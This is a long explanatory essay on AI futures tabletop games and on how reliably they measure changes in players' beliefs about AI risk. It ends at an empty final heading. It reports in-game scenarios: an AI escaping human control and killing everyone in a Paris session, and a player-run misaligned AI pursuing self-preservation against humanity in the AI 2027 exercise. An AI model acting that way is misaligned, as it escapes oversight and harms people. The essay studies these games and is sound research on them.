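# How AI futures games change players' beliefs about AI risk, and how well the changes are measured

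## What the games are and what they are meant to teach

AI futures games are tabletop exercises about the arrival of very powerful AI. In a tabletop exercise, players take assigned roles and respond to a scenario as it unfolds, while a facilitator narrates events and decides what the players' actions achieve. The roles are mostly governments and AI companies, though in some games one player plays the AI. The scenarios usually centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Many also include misaligned AI, which is AI whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intend.

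People who run or play AI futures games often report that players left with different views about AI. It helps to judge these reports by what happened during the game and what was recorded, both of which differ between the three main games. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed Intelligence Rising. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built an exercise on that scenario. RAND, an American policy research organization, runs a series called "Day After AGI".

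### A session of Intelligence Rising

The game goes back to July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI. It "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page about the game. For the next two years, Avin and collaborators ran free-form versions in which players could attempt anything and the outcome depended on the facilitator's own view of the world. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 such events, with 3 to 70 people each. A design workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first structured version. The team moved the game online in 2020 and resumed in-person sessions in 2022, when the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay took over its development.

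A standard session takes about four hours and has between four and twelve players. They split into four teams, two playing states (the United States and China) and two playing technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In an early eight-player version, each state team had a president and a defense chief, and each company team had a chief executive and the head of its AI lab. Every team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (Axios, 2025) describes a version played at a table with cards and dice. Other groups have played on laptops, using shared slides and chat channels.

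According to the players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins if one of its scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a "transformative" technology. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team completes a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures. Players therefore learn in the first few minutes, before anything in the game has suggested it, that unsafe AI can make all four teams lose.

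A session has four to six turns, each covering two years of game time and taking roughly half an hour. In each turn, the teams negotiate, and then each team commits to two open-ended policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. In the games reviewed in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), a US government team offered more visas to AI researchers, a Chinese team launched a covert operation to copy Alphabet's research, and a Microsoft team signed a treaty against further capabilities research but secretly continued it. The briefing slides require at least one of the two actions to be public. The limit of two is meant to make attention scarce, so a government that acts on an election or on Taiwan can do less about AI that turn.

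Separately, each team allocates its AI research effort, measured in units of "talent". The research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances must come before others. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for language and world-modeling and one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. An early advance in the language lane unlocks products and capabilities that raise a team's scores, such as automated propaganda, which adds one point of soft power. Some applications also bring "concerns", harms that will hold the world back unless someone uses an action to address them. The fourth and last level has two possible systems. One is AGI, which the designers specify as an agentic, goal-driven system. The other is "comprehensive AI services", researcher Eric Drexler's proposal for many specialized services that together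 do the work of a general system.

The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, handling secret ones privately. Much of the outcome depends on dice: players roll several, and each five or six counts as a success. The rules also leave a lot to the facilitator's judgment, which partly determines, for example, whether an American team can nationalize a company or how safe a newly built system is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their three facilitators handled such cases differently.

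A TIME reporter watched twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers play in Paris and described the game in *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Research breakthroughs brought human-level systems within reach by 2027, but no team put anything into safety research that turn. The moderator warned that a catastrophe was now a matter of time and that the teams might stand a chance if they worked together, but they kept racing. One team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone with novel nanotechnology.

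This moderator refereed the game and also told the players, during play, what their choices implied about AI in the real world. A player who left more worried could have been swayed by the vivid story or by an afternoon of listening to a specialist explain why it was going badly.

After the game ends, players leave their roles and hold a debrief, where they say what they took from the game. Avin and colleagues describe this most fully, for the free-form version. The facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and players judge how well they served their character's goals and discuss the final state of the world and anything that surprised them. They also record disagreements with how the facilitator chose or resolved actions. The facilitator tells them that the game assumes faster technical progress than many experts expect. The debrief is meant to correct the facilitator's blind spots and help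 players remember the lessons. Players' comments are evidence about their views, but they make these comments while they are still being taught.

Very little of what happens in the games is recorded in a way that shows what players believe. Between September 2020 and July 2024, the team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. It had fields for the date, place, group, main events and any changes to the format, along with a ranking of eleven themes such as espionage, military threats and agreements between states. Facilitators completed it for 17 of 43 games, and for about a quarter of the games they also wrote a report for the client. The forms and reports record what the characters did. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it, the form had no place for what the players thought about AI before or after the game. CSER lists participant surveys among its evaluation methods,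 but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left survey results to a later publication.

### Playing the AI, and advising a president

*AI 2027* forecasts superhuman AI by the end of 2027, with AI systems speeding up the research that produces their successors. The AI Futures Project's exercise is set during that acceleration. It opens in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose this date because they considered it the last moment in their scenario that feels anything like a robust prediction, according to a quotation on the page for a Munich session, Parzival's *ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise*. Later hosts have moved the date. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance announced a session in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* that opens in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee.

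The sessions last three to four hours. Each turn covers much less game time than in Intelligence Rising (one to three months in the Montréal version). There is no research tree, because AI ability rises on a schedule that the designers set beforehand. Players take roles such as the US government, China, the leading company's management, its safety team, or the press and public. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

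One player has the unusual role of playing the AI. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who took this role in a session with about a dozen people, began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The roll made it misaligned but not malicious. It would put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose between them. Adler then pursued that goal while the other players tried to stop him or failed to notice. He notes that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he did. Even so, the game teaches a different lesson from Intelligence Rising, where an unsafe system is mostly the result of a bad roll at the end, because here the other players watch a person work out, turn by turn, how an AI with the wrong goals might get its way.

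RAND's exercise takes two hours, needs no preparation, and puts 10 to 16 players on a single team, with no board. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) traces the format to RAND's older "Day After" method for policy exercises. It is an after-action report, an organizer's account of what happened and what was learned, and it covers four sessions. In those sessions, players acted as senior members of the National Security Council, and the facilitator, as National Security Advisor, led them toward a recommendation for the president.

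The "Robot Insurgency" scenario has two turns, set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise much like today's. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. One week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, describes a scenario that opens without a rogue AI. China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company announces that it has already reached AGI and wants government support.

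The facilitator closes by asking players to look back on their first responses. Some groups also work backward to what could have prevented the crisis. RAND's record is much more detailed than the Intelligence Rising form because a dedicated notetaker follows the whole discussion. The notetaker listens for the issues the group's judgment depended on, the capabilities it wished it had, and the "playbooks", or response plans, that someone should write in advance. These notes can show what a group of officials wanted in a crisis, but they were not designed to show whether players' opinions of AI changed during the game.

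### Exploring futures and raising awareness

Organizers state two purposes for the games, which call for different kinds of evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that Intelligence Rising is meant to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks (existential risks threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects). They add that the game is mainly for teaching.

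When a game is meant for exploration, the players supply moves and reactions that no single analyst would have thought of, and the organizer learns more about how a race or a treaty might unfold. Such a game can succeed even if no player's opinions change. RAND's series comes closest to this purpose. Rich Girven, who reported 52 runs across nine scenarios when the first after-action report came out, described its aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND has since run hundreds, and its current page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, also lists preparing the participants themselves as an aim, so the series is partly meant to teach. Adler describes the AI Futures Project's exercise as a way to understand rapid AI development and navigate it better.

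Games meant to raise awareness aim to change players' beliefs. The first function CSER lists for Intelligence Rising is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and business and to students. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris session, told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". By this standard, a session that leaves players unmoved has failed, so a facilitator who reports belief change is reporting that the game worked.

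CSER is open about wanting to change players' minds, which is also a normal aim of teaching. But the people who want the change have often designed the game, run the session and judged the result themselves, which affects how far the reports can be relied on. A game can also succeed in teaching something false. TIME's reporter observed that the makers of Intelligence Rising expect very powerful AI within a few years, think it likely to be dangerous, and built the rules on that view. A survey could show that players came to share this view, but not whether the session had informed or misled them, because the results would look the same either way.

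### What might change

"Players changed their minds" can mean at least three things: their risk estimates changed, they began to take seriously a danger they had never considered, or they came to feel a danger more keenly. A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a stated AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Someone who put extinction from AI at 2 percent before a game and 10 percent after it has a higher risk estimate. Someone who only finds the idea easier to picture may not, so the phrases "feel more plausible" and "a more visceral sense" don't show whether a player's estimate rose. A person can take a danger seriously without giving it a probability, and can feel it more keenly while thinking it exactly as likely as before.

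A timeline is a person's estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Estimates can be compared only if that level stays fixed, and the games do not share a definition of it. TIME describes AGI as a system that does almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person, which is a higher bar than matching people. In Intelligence Rising, AGI is the goal-driven system at the top of the tree. Smith and colleagues state that the definition is contested. A player who answers "2040" before a game and "2032" after it may have come to expect faster progress, or may have adopted a looser definition of AGI.

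A policy preference is what a player personally thinks should be done, such as whether governments should license large AI models or seek a treaty with China. It need not follow from the other two. Two people can leave the same game equally frightened, but one may want a pause in AI development while the other wants their own country to develop advanced AI first.

Policy preferences are also the easiest of the three to confuse with something else, namely in-role decisions, which are choices made on behalf of the character or institution being played. The Paris players who cut off China's chips were doing what they thought an American administration would do, so the move doesn't show whether any of them favor export controls. The distinction is less clear in RAND's exercise, where players represent the interests of an office without having to imitate anyone who has held it, and some have held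 similar posts. When a former deputy secretary urges the president to cooperate with Beijing, that may be a personal conviction or part of the role, and the notes will be the same in both cases.

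## How a change in belief is measured

Decisions made in role can't show what the players themselves believe, so the organizer has to ask them. A game has changed a player's belief if the player now holds a different view from the one they would have held at that moment without playing. If Y(1) is the risk estimate a player gives after the game, and Y(0) is the estimate the same person would have given without it, the game's effect on that player is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both numbers, because a person either has played or hasn't. The organizer therefore has to estimate Y(0), and a claim that the game changed players' minds is only as reliable as that estimate.

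### Comparing players with people who have not played

The most reliable way to estimate Y(0), what players would have believed had they not played, is to choose at random who plays and also question those who don't. Suppose 48 people sign up for a game. The organizer draws lots: 24 play this week, 24 wait until next month, and all 48 answer the same questions before and after the first group plays. Both groups wanted to play, and both see the same news in between. If the players' answers change more than the others', the cause is either the game or luck, and a statistical test estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap that large. The trial protocol *Efficacy of Mobile Serious Games in Increasing HIV Risk Perception in Swaziland* describes this design for a phone game, with half the participants on a waiting list.

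*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), a study of interactive tutorials about AI, shows how results can mislead without a control group. On one topic, the average score of people who used the interactive tutorial rose from 0.53 to 0.67. The basic control group also improved, from 0.46 to 0.58, so the tutorial group gained only about 0.02 more. On a task in another topic, which asked people to propose solutions, the tutorial group rose from 0.65 to 0.86, while the control group rose only from 0.69 to 0.72. The tutorial users' scores alone would have shown both gains, but not that the control group improved almost as much on the first topic.

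The result also depends on what the comparison group does. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two randomized experiments on a personalized AI simulation of distant policy risks. The simulation made the risks feel 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations closer than writing about something unrelated did (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers), but only 0.36 and 0.38 closer than reading a short scenario by an expert did. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, describe the same pattern in medical training, where effects are large compared with no teaching and small compared with another active method.

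Comparing players of an AI futures game with people on a waiting list to play would show whether an afternoon of play changes views at all. Testing whether the game changes views more than a talk does would require a comparison group that spends the afternoon listening to the same facilitator explain the same dangers.

The experiments in *The As-If Machine* also give a reason to measure policy preferences separately, because making a danger feel closer did not reliably change what people wanted done about it. Attitudes to satellite cybersecurity moved by 0.54 and 0.67 standard deviations relative to the two comparison groups. Attitudes to science funding moved by only 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 change was not statistically significant.

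A randomized comparison estimates the average effect of playing. If half the players became more worried and half less, the average could be zero even though everyone changed their mind. The comparison also can't show which part of the session caused a change, and its result applies only to the sort of people who signed up.

### Asking the same questions before and after

In a matched pre/post survey, players answer the same questions before and after a game, and the organizer links each player's answers. The earlier answer is used as an estimate of Y(0), the answer the player would have given afterward without playing. The organizer can see which players changed their answers, in which direction and by how much, which group averages don't show. To link the answers without names, each player can invent a code and write it on both forms.

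Comparing a player's survey answers from before and after the game assumes that the answers would have stayed the same without it. The assumption is fairly safe if the two surveys are a few hours apart, and much less safe if a major AI story breaks between them. Even over a few hours, players who first give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones the second time, and players may sense what the organizer hopes to hear and answer accordingly.

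The best large example is *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018), which studied 39 sessions of the game World Climate. Players negotiate as delegates to UN climate talks, and a computer model shows the warming that would follow from their pledges. Of 2,042 players, 42 percent completed usable surveys before and after the game that could be matched. On a scale from 0 to 1, their sense of urgency about climate change rose from 0.74 to 0.79. With so many players, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the study had no comparison group of non-players, and every player was asked to complete the first survey, so the researchers could not rule out that the survey itself had affected players' views. They suggest giving the first survey to a random subset of players in future.

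MIT Sloan's *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018), a press release about the same research, led instead with the 81 percent of participants who showed increased motivation to combat climate change. The post-game survey had asked players directly whether the game affected their motivation. Both results can be true, since many people can each change a little, but someone who saw only the 81 percent would probably imagine a much bigger change than five hundredths of the scale.

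An unmatched survey asks the same questions before and after the game but doesn't link each player's two sets of answers. The organizer can compare only the two averages, which may come from different people. In World Climate, 75 percent of players answered the first survey and 62 percent the second. If the least worried players leave before the second survey, average concern rises even if nobody changes their mind. An unmatched survey is still useful when nearly everyone answers both times, because the two groups are then nearly the same.

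### Asking players whether they changed

Many organizers don't survey players before the game. They rely on retrospective self-reports, in which players say afterwards that the game changed their view. To give that one answer, a player has to work out their current opinion, guess what it would have been without the game, and report the difference.

Noah Wilson, who argues for a mass movement on AI safety, used this kind of question in a pilot study of written explainers for *Effective AI Outreach*. Wilson recruited 100 Americans: 20 friends and relatives, and 80 people paid through an online research platform. Each read one of four short texts: a report that experts are worried, an explanation of how an AI might pursue its goals too literally, a comparison of humanity to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company, or a story about gradual loss of control. Readers then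 answered whether the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and whether it had affected their views on federal regulation. The whole exercise took about three minutes on average.

Seventy-nine percent of respondents reported more concern (27 percent slightly more, 31 percent moderately more and 21 percent much more). Nineteen percent reported no change and 2 percent less concern. About 80 percent said they had become more supportive of regulation. Wilson concluded that the study confirms short texts can readily influence people's perceptions of AI risk.

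The answer options were lopsided, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned". Wilson scored them from −1 to 3, so random answers would average 1.0, the score for "slightly more concerned". The actual average was 1.5. Random assignment doesn't help much here, because everyone read a text and only the choice of text was random. It could have shown that one text worked better than another. The loss-of-control story did score highest, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be chance (p = 0.18).

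There is also good evidence that people answer this type of question badly. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) compared answers to such questions with results from randomized experiments. In one experiment, people read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator accused of sexual harassment. Asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support Cornish, 87 percent of Democrats answered "less likely", while most Republicans answered that it made no difference. Comparing people who had read about the accusation with people who had not showed that it changed Democrats' support by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale but cut Republicans' support by two points. The Democrats had used a question about change to report their existing dislike of Cornish.

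Across 20 such comparisons, questions about change gave the wrong direction for the effect 12 times, a count repeated in the *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*. A reader who was already alarmed about AI could likewise tick "much more concerned" to express that alarm. This error rate may not apply to AI risk, because most of Graham and Coppock's topics were partisan and many people have no settled side on AI risk to report. A closer parallel is a test that the survey company SurveyMonkey ran during the COVID pandemic, after a new variant appeared. When asked directly whether they had become more concerned, 39 percent of people said yes, compared with 17 percent under a better form of question.

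Graham and Coppock recommend a better form of the question. After a game, the organizer would first ask for the player's current risk estimate, and then ask, "Imagine that you had not played today. What would your estimate have been?" The organizer then subtracts the second answer from the first. This method got the direction of change wrong in 3 of the 20 comparisons. The second answer is still a guess by someone who may misremember their earlier view, but it is the best option left for an organizer who forgot to run a survey beforehand. Simply asking for people's current opinion before the ordinary question about change also cut the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points.

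Wilson's result supports only the claim that most readers were willing to report more concern right after reading. To test whether the reading raised their concern, Wilson could have added a fifth group that read something unrelated and asked all five groups to state their current level of concern. At the rate Wilson paid, another 20 people would have cost about $31, though a group that small would reveal only a fairly large effect.

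### Debriefs and facilitators' impressions

A remark in a debrief is a retrospective self-report made without a standard question. It can reveal something a questionnaire would miss. For example, a player might mention that they had never considered that a company could hide a dangerous result from its own government, which a rating on a scale from 1 to 7 would not show. However, remarks are poor evidence of how many people changed their beliefs. If three players out of twelve say the game frightened them, the other nine may stay silent because they agree, disagree or want to leave. If they do speak, what they say may be influenced by what they just heard.

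*The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes participants' reactions to an exercise from what they learned. It lists debriefs and feedback surveys as ways to capture reactions, and assessments before and after the exercise as ways to capture learning. It also recommends a second feedback session days or weeks later, once people have had time to reflect. For AI futures games, this would be an easy way to find out whether a change of view lasts after the game, especially if players answered the original questions again.

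The weakest evidence is a facilitator's impression that players left with different views. The facilitator is guessing both Y(1) and Y(0) for other people, usually after meeting them that day and watching them play a role for most of that time. Dramatic changes of mind are also easier to remember than cases where little changed. Still, an experienced facilitator has seen dozens of groups, and a pattern that keeps recurring is worth asking about in a questionnaire. Zacharis and colleagues want separate observers who "capture everything while influencing nothing". These observers would improve the record of what players did and said, but they can't see what players believe either.

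### Wording the questions

Even a randomized experiment will give misleading results if the game changes how players understand the question, as it can by changing what they take "AGI" to mean. A question about "the danger from AI" is equally open to interpretation. Players must decide which danger it refers to, by when, and how the rest of the world responds, and a game gives them vivid answers to all three.

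The cure is to state the event, the date and the conditions. Questions for the three kinds of belief might read:

- "What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that AI causes the death of at least 90 percent of humanity before 2050, if governments impose no new limits on its development?"
- "By what year will there be a 50 percent chance that one AI system can do any job done entirely on a computer, as well as an experienced professional and at lower cost, if no war or ban interrupts its development? You may answer 'never'."
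- "Should the US Congress pass a law by the end of 2027 that requires a federal license to train any AI model costing more than $1 billion, even if China passes no such law?" (1 = strongly oppose, 7 = strongly support)

All three need an instruction to answer as yourself and not as your character.

The date can change the answer a lot. Wilson cites a 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 9 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. The condition matters because a player might come to think both that unregulated AI is more dangerous and that governments will intervene. Without the condition, those two changes could cancel out and leave the player's risk estimate unchanged.

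Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, specify an event and a condition (that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded) but no date, and have respondents choose among seven ranges instead of giving a number. Asking for a number avoids two errors that ranges can introduce. With ranges, a person who moved from 21 to 39 percent would appear not to have moved, and one who moved from 39 to 41 percent would appear to have moved 20 points if each range is scored at its midpoint.

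Policy questions are often even vaguer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement "AI requires regulation". This is reasonable for measuring a population's general attitudes, but a player who moves from 5 to 6 may not favor any law they opposed before the game, and two players who both answer 7 may want contradictory laws. Answers are easier to interpret when the question names a specific policy, the government that would adopt it and a deadline. Naming a drawback, such as the possibility that China won't follow, also discourages people from agreeing just because regulation sounds sensible.

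### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Twelve players answer the above risk question before and after a game, and the organizer pairs each player's two answers.

| Player | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 30 | +10 |
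| 9 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 11 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 12 | 60 | 55 | −5 |

Six players raise their estimates, one lowers theirs and five don't change. The mean rises 2.4 points, from 21.1 to 23.5 percent, and the median rises from 15 to 17.5. An organizer could truthfully say that six times as many players became more worried as less worried.

A sign test measures how surprising that is. It leaves out the five players who didn't move and gives the probability that seven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to one. Of the 128 possible sequences, 8 have six or more heads and 8 have six or more tails, so the probability is 16/128, or p = 0.125. This is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, which would have been met only if all seven players had moved in the same direction. The test doesn't show that the game had no effect. A 95 percent confidence interval for the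 mean change, the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.4 to 5.2 points, so the game might have done nothing or might have raised estimates by five points.

Matching each player's answers across the two surveys matters a lot in a group this small. If players 1, 2 and 3 had left before the second survey and the organizer had compared only the averages, the average would have risen from 21 to 30 percent. That is more than three times the true rise, because the second average would have left out the three least worried players.

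Which player's belief changed most also depends on the scale. Player 1 went from 1 to 2 percent, a change of one percentage point, and player 11 went from 50 to 60 percent, a change of ten. The order reverses if the changes are measured as proportional increases in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Player 1's odds slightly more than doubled, from 1/99 to 2/98, while player 11's rose by half, from 1 to 1.5. Player 2, who went from 2 to 5 percent, had the largest proportional increase of all the players.

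A change in belief can be measured in percentage points or in odds. Points better show how much more harm a player now expects, while odds better show how strongly the game acted as evidence for that player. An average in points mostly reflects players who started near 50%, so a report should give the individual answers, or at least both measures.

### How many players, and how many tables

The number of players needed depends on how large the change is compared with how much it varies from person to person. Let d be the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level, a paired comparison needs roughly

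n = 7.85 / d²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values from the normal curve that correspond to the 5 percent level and the 80 percent chance. The formula gives about 32 people for d = 0.5, which Naqvi and colleagues raise to 34 with a small correction, and 196 for d = 0.2. Some studies, such as the one by Rooney-Varga and colleagues, calculate d by dividing by the spread of the answers instead of the spread of the changes, and that d can't be used in this formula.

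In the invented example, the changes have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so d is about 0.55 and the formula gives a sample size of about 27 players. Planning the next study around that number would be risky, because twelve people give a very rough estimate of d. Naqvi and colleagues warn against using the effect found in a pilot to plan a later study. Zacharis and colleagues caution against overanalyzing fewer than 30 data points, and one table of players provides only twelve.

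The formula also assumes that the players' changes are independent of one another, which is not true of players at the same table. They hear the same facilitator, argue with each other for hours, and see the same ending. If bad dice rolls lead to an AI killing everyone in the game, that ending could frighten all twelve players at a table, and their changes in belief may then be closer to one piece of evidence about the game than to twelve.

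Statisticians describe this with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in players' changes that comes from differences between tables. With m players at each table, the number of players needed grows by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 96 players sit at eight tables of 12 and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, so the players provide as much information as 30 independent people. They would count as 96 if ρ were 0, and as only eight if ρ were 1, because everyone at a table would then change by exactly the same amount. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values of ρ in practice between 0 and 0.2, so this example is at the high end. At ρ = 0.05, the same players would count as about 62. ρ could plausibly be closer to 0.2 in a game where a whole table shares one ending than in an ordinary class, but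 an organizer would need data from several tables to know.

Adding tables gives more information than adding the same number of players to existing tables. If answers from players at the same table have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, eight tables provide at most as much information as 40 independent people, however many players sit at each. Detecting an effect of d = 0.5 would take 34 independent players. With tables of 12, an organizer would need 3.2 times as many, or about 109 players, which means ten tables. A long-running program such as Intelligence Rising could collect that many answers by giving players the same short form before and after each session.

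## What Intelligence Rising reports about its players

The main published account of how Intelligence Rising affects its players is based on the recollections of three facilitators and contains no survey answers from players. In it, Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Five games were held at conferences with 20 to 60 players each, and the rest usually had 8 to 12, so roughly 400 to 750 people probably took part, enough for a large survey.

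### How the facilitators pooled their impressions

Shahar Avin ran 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. All three helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, ran none of the games and led the collection of the others' reflections.

Saeri and the facilitators agreed on three questions for the facilitators to answer: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviors keep recurring in the games, and how the facilitators' own views had changed. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms they had filled in after their own games. Forms existed for only 17 of the 43 games, so the facilitators relied on memory for many of the others, helped by the occasional report to a client. Each facilitator wrote a list of answers alone. Saeri then put the answers on an online whiteboard,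 and the facilitators grouped them, named the groups and discussed them.

The three facilitators wrote their lists separately, which stopped one person's opinion from setting the agenda. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the reflections are not independent, because the three had been exchanging lessons from their games for years. They also don't report how many lists contained each point, so a reader can't tell whether all three made an observation or one made it and the others accepted it.

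None of the three questions was about what players came to believe. Most of the claims about players are in a later section of the paper, "Other insights", which collects points the authors noticed while organizing their material but could not fit under the main questions. The procedure therefore supports the paper's claims about races and treaties better than its claims about changes of mind.

### What the facilitators say changed

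The facilitators' broadest claim is that players' beliefs can change a lot. They write that this was not obvious to them when they started. The table sorts their claims by the kind of belief and by how the facilitators learned of it.

| What the facilitators report | Kind of belief | How they know |
|---|---|---|
| Big changes in players' beliefs are possible | Not specified | Contact with players during and just after games |
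| Transformative AI comes to seem possible and open to discussion | Plausibility, which is related to timelines | Contact with players during and just after games |
| Players arrive fairly confident about how AI will progress and come to appreciate how uncertain it is | Timeline (how wide the range is, not which year) | Facilitators' recollection |
| Players learn humility about plans, and see how much cybersecurity and computing power matter | Understanding of strategy | Contact with players during and just after games |
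| Players better understand the motives and limits of governments and companies | Understanding of other actors | Contact with players during and just after games |
| Concern moves from privacy, disinformation and bias to catastrophe | Attention to different risks, mostly in role | Watching play |

None of these claims is about a player's risk estimate or policy preference. The paper's policy recommendations, such as preparing early for the possible nationalization of AI companies, are the authors' own and not opinions that players reported.

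"Big changes are possible" is also a modest claim, since it would be true if one player in 43 games had changed their mind completely. A facilitator who remembers such a player has decent evidence that it can happen. But the paper doesn't report how many players changed their minds or in which direction, and it gives no example, so it can't support the more interesting claim that the game usually has this effect.

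The facilitators say transformative AI becomes easier to discuss because the game lays out a concrete path from the present to a very different world, which gives people an opening to raise subjects that could seem too speculative or controversial at work. This can happen without any change in private belief. In 38 of the 43 games, the players belonged to an existing group, such as a company, a think tank or a university course. Someone in such a group may have taken transformative AI seriously for years, and may learn from the game only that colleagues are willing to talk about it. That could matter a lot to the organization, but it wouldn't show up in a survey of private opinions. Measuring it would require a question like "How comfortable would you be raising this at a staff meeting?", preferably asked some weeks after the game, because people who talk freely about AI at an event on AI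 may not do so back at work.

The facilitators also say that this kind of experience is often better than abstract discussion at conveying how large and fast AI-driven change could be. The study had no comparison group, so it could not test this claim.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that players generally arrive with some confidence in their beliefs about AI progress, and that the game brings them to appreciate the high uncertainty found in surveys of experts. Suppose a player expects AGI between 2038 and 2042 before the game and between 2028 and 2070 after it. The player's best guess may still be 2040, so an organizer who asks only for the year by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving would see no change. To detect the wider range, the organizer would also have to ask for the 10 percent and 90 percent years.

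Growing uncertainty could also move players in opposite directions. A player who was sure that AGI was a century away would have to consider it more likely to arrive soon, while a player who was sure it would arrive within three years would have to consider it more likely to arrive later. Both would have learned what the facilitators hoped to teach, but the group's average forecast might not change.

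The last claim in the table is the easiest to misread, because the AI in the game becomes more powerful each turn. In the first couple of turns, players tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and algorithmic bias, and later they usually turned to catastrophic risks. The facilitators take this as a sign that the game expands players' views of how many dangers there are and how severe they could be. But a player who represents the US president in the fifth turn has to deal with a system that could kill everyone, and will talk about that whatever they think of AI outside the game.

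The pattern was strongest in games held before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which were 27 of the 43 games according to the dates in the paper. The facilitators noticed that later players arrived knowing more about AI risk, so their views may have had less room to change. Not everyone made the shift. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that some players on government teams were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons while companies were trying to build radically transformative AI, the paper's term for AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A simple test of the shift would be to ask players, out of role, to name their three greatest worries about AI before and after the game.

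Players' moves on safety are a misleading guide to their beliefs. In almost every game, at least one team became an advocate for AI safety, sometimes midway through. The facilitators suggest that players were perhaps beginning to recognize the risks, but allow that the player may already have cared about safety or that the team was cynically trying to gain soft power. Yet no team in any of the games chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly gave the deploying team that choice in almost all games and many players already knew the arguments about AI safety. Players were more likely trying to win than expressing sincere opinions, which would seem to imply that they became more worried about AI in the middle of the game and lost interest in the danger by the end.

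The paper also reports that many players objected to a scenario in which one company becomes rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this under the heading of common misconceptions, though they concede that the players may have had a realistic view of markets. They compare the scenario with the dominance of the East India Company in the 1700s and suggest that players might find it hard to imagine a future so unlike the present. The objections show that players don't simply accept whatever the game presents. But the heading also shows a difficulty with letting designers judge what players learned, because they may treat agreement with their own views as insight and disagreement as misconception.

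The claims about players' beliefs are facilitators' impressions from direct contact with players during and immediately after games, and the paper says they "should be taken as such". It refers readers to a separate study of players, which uses surveys and interviews, for more rigorous evidence.

### The missing survey results

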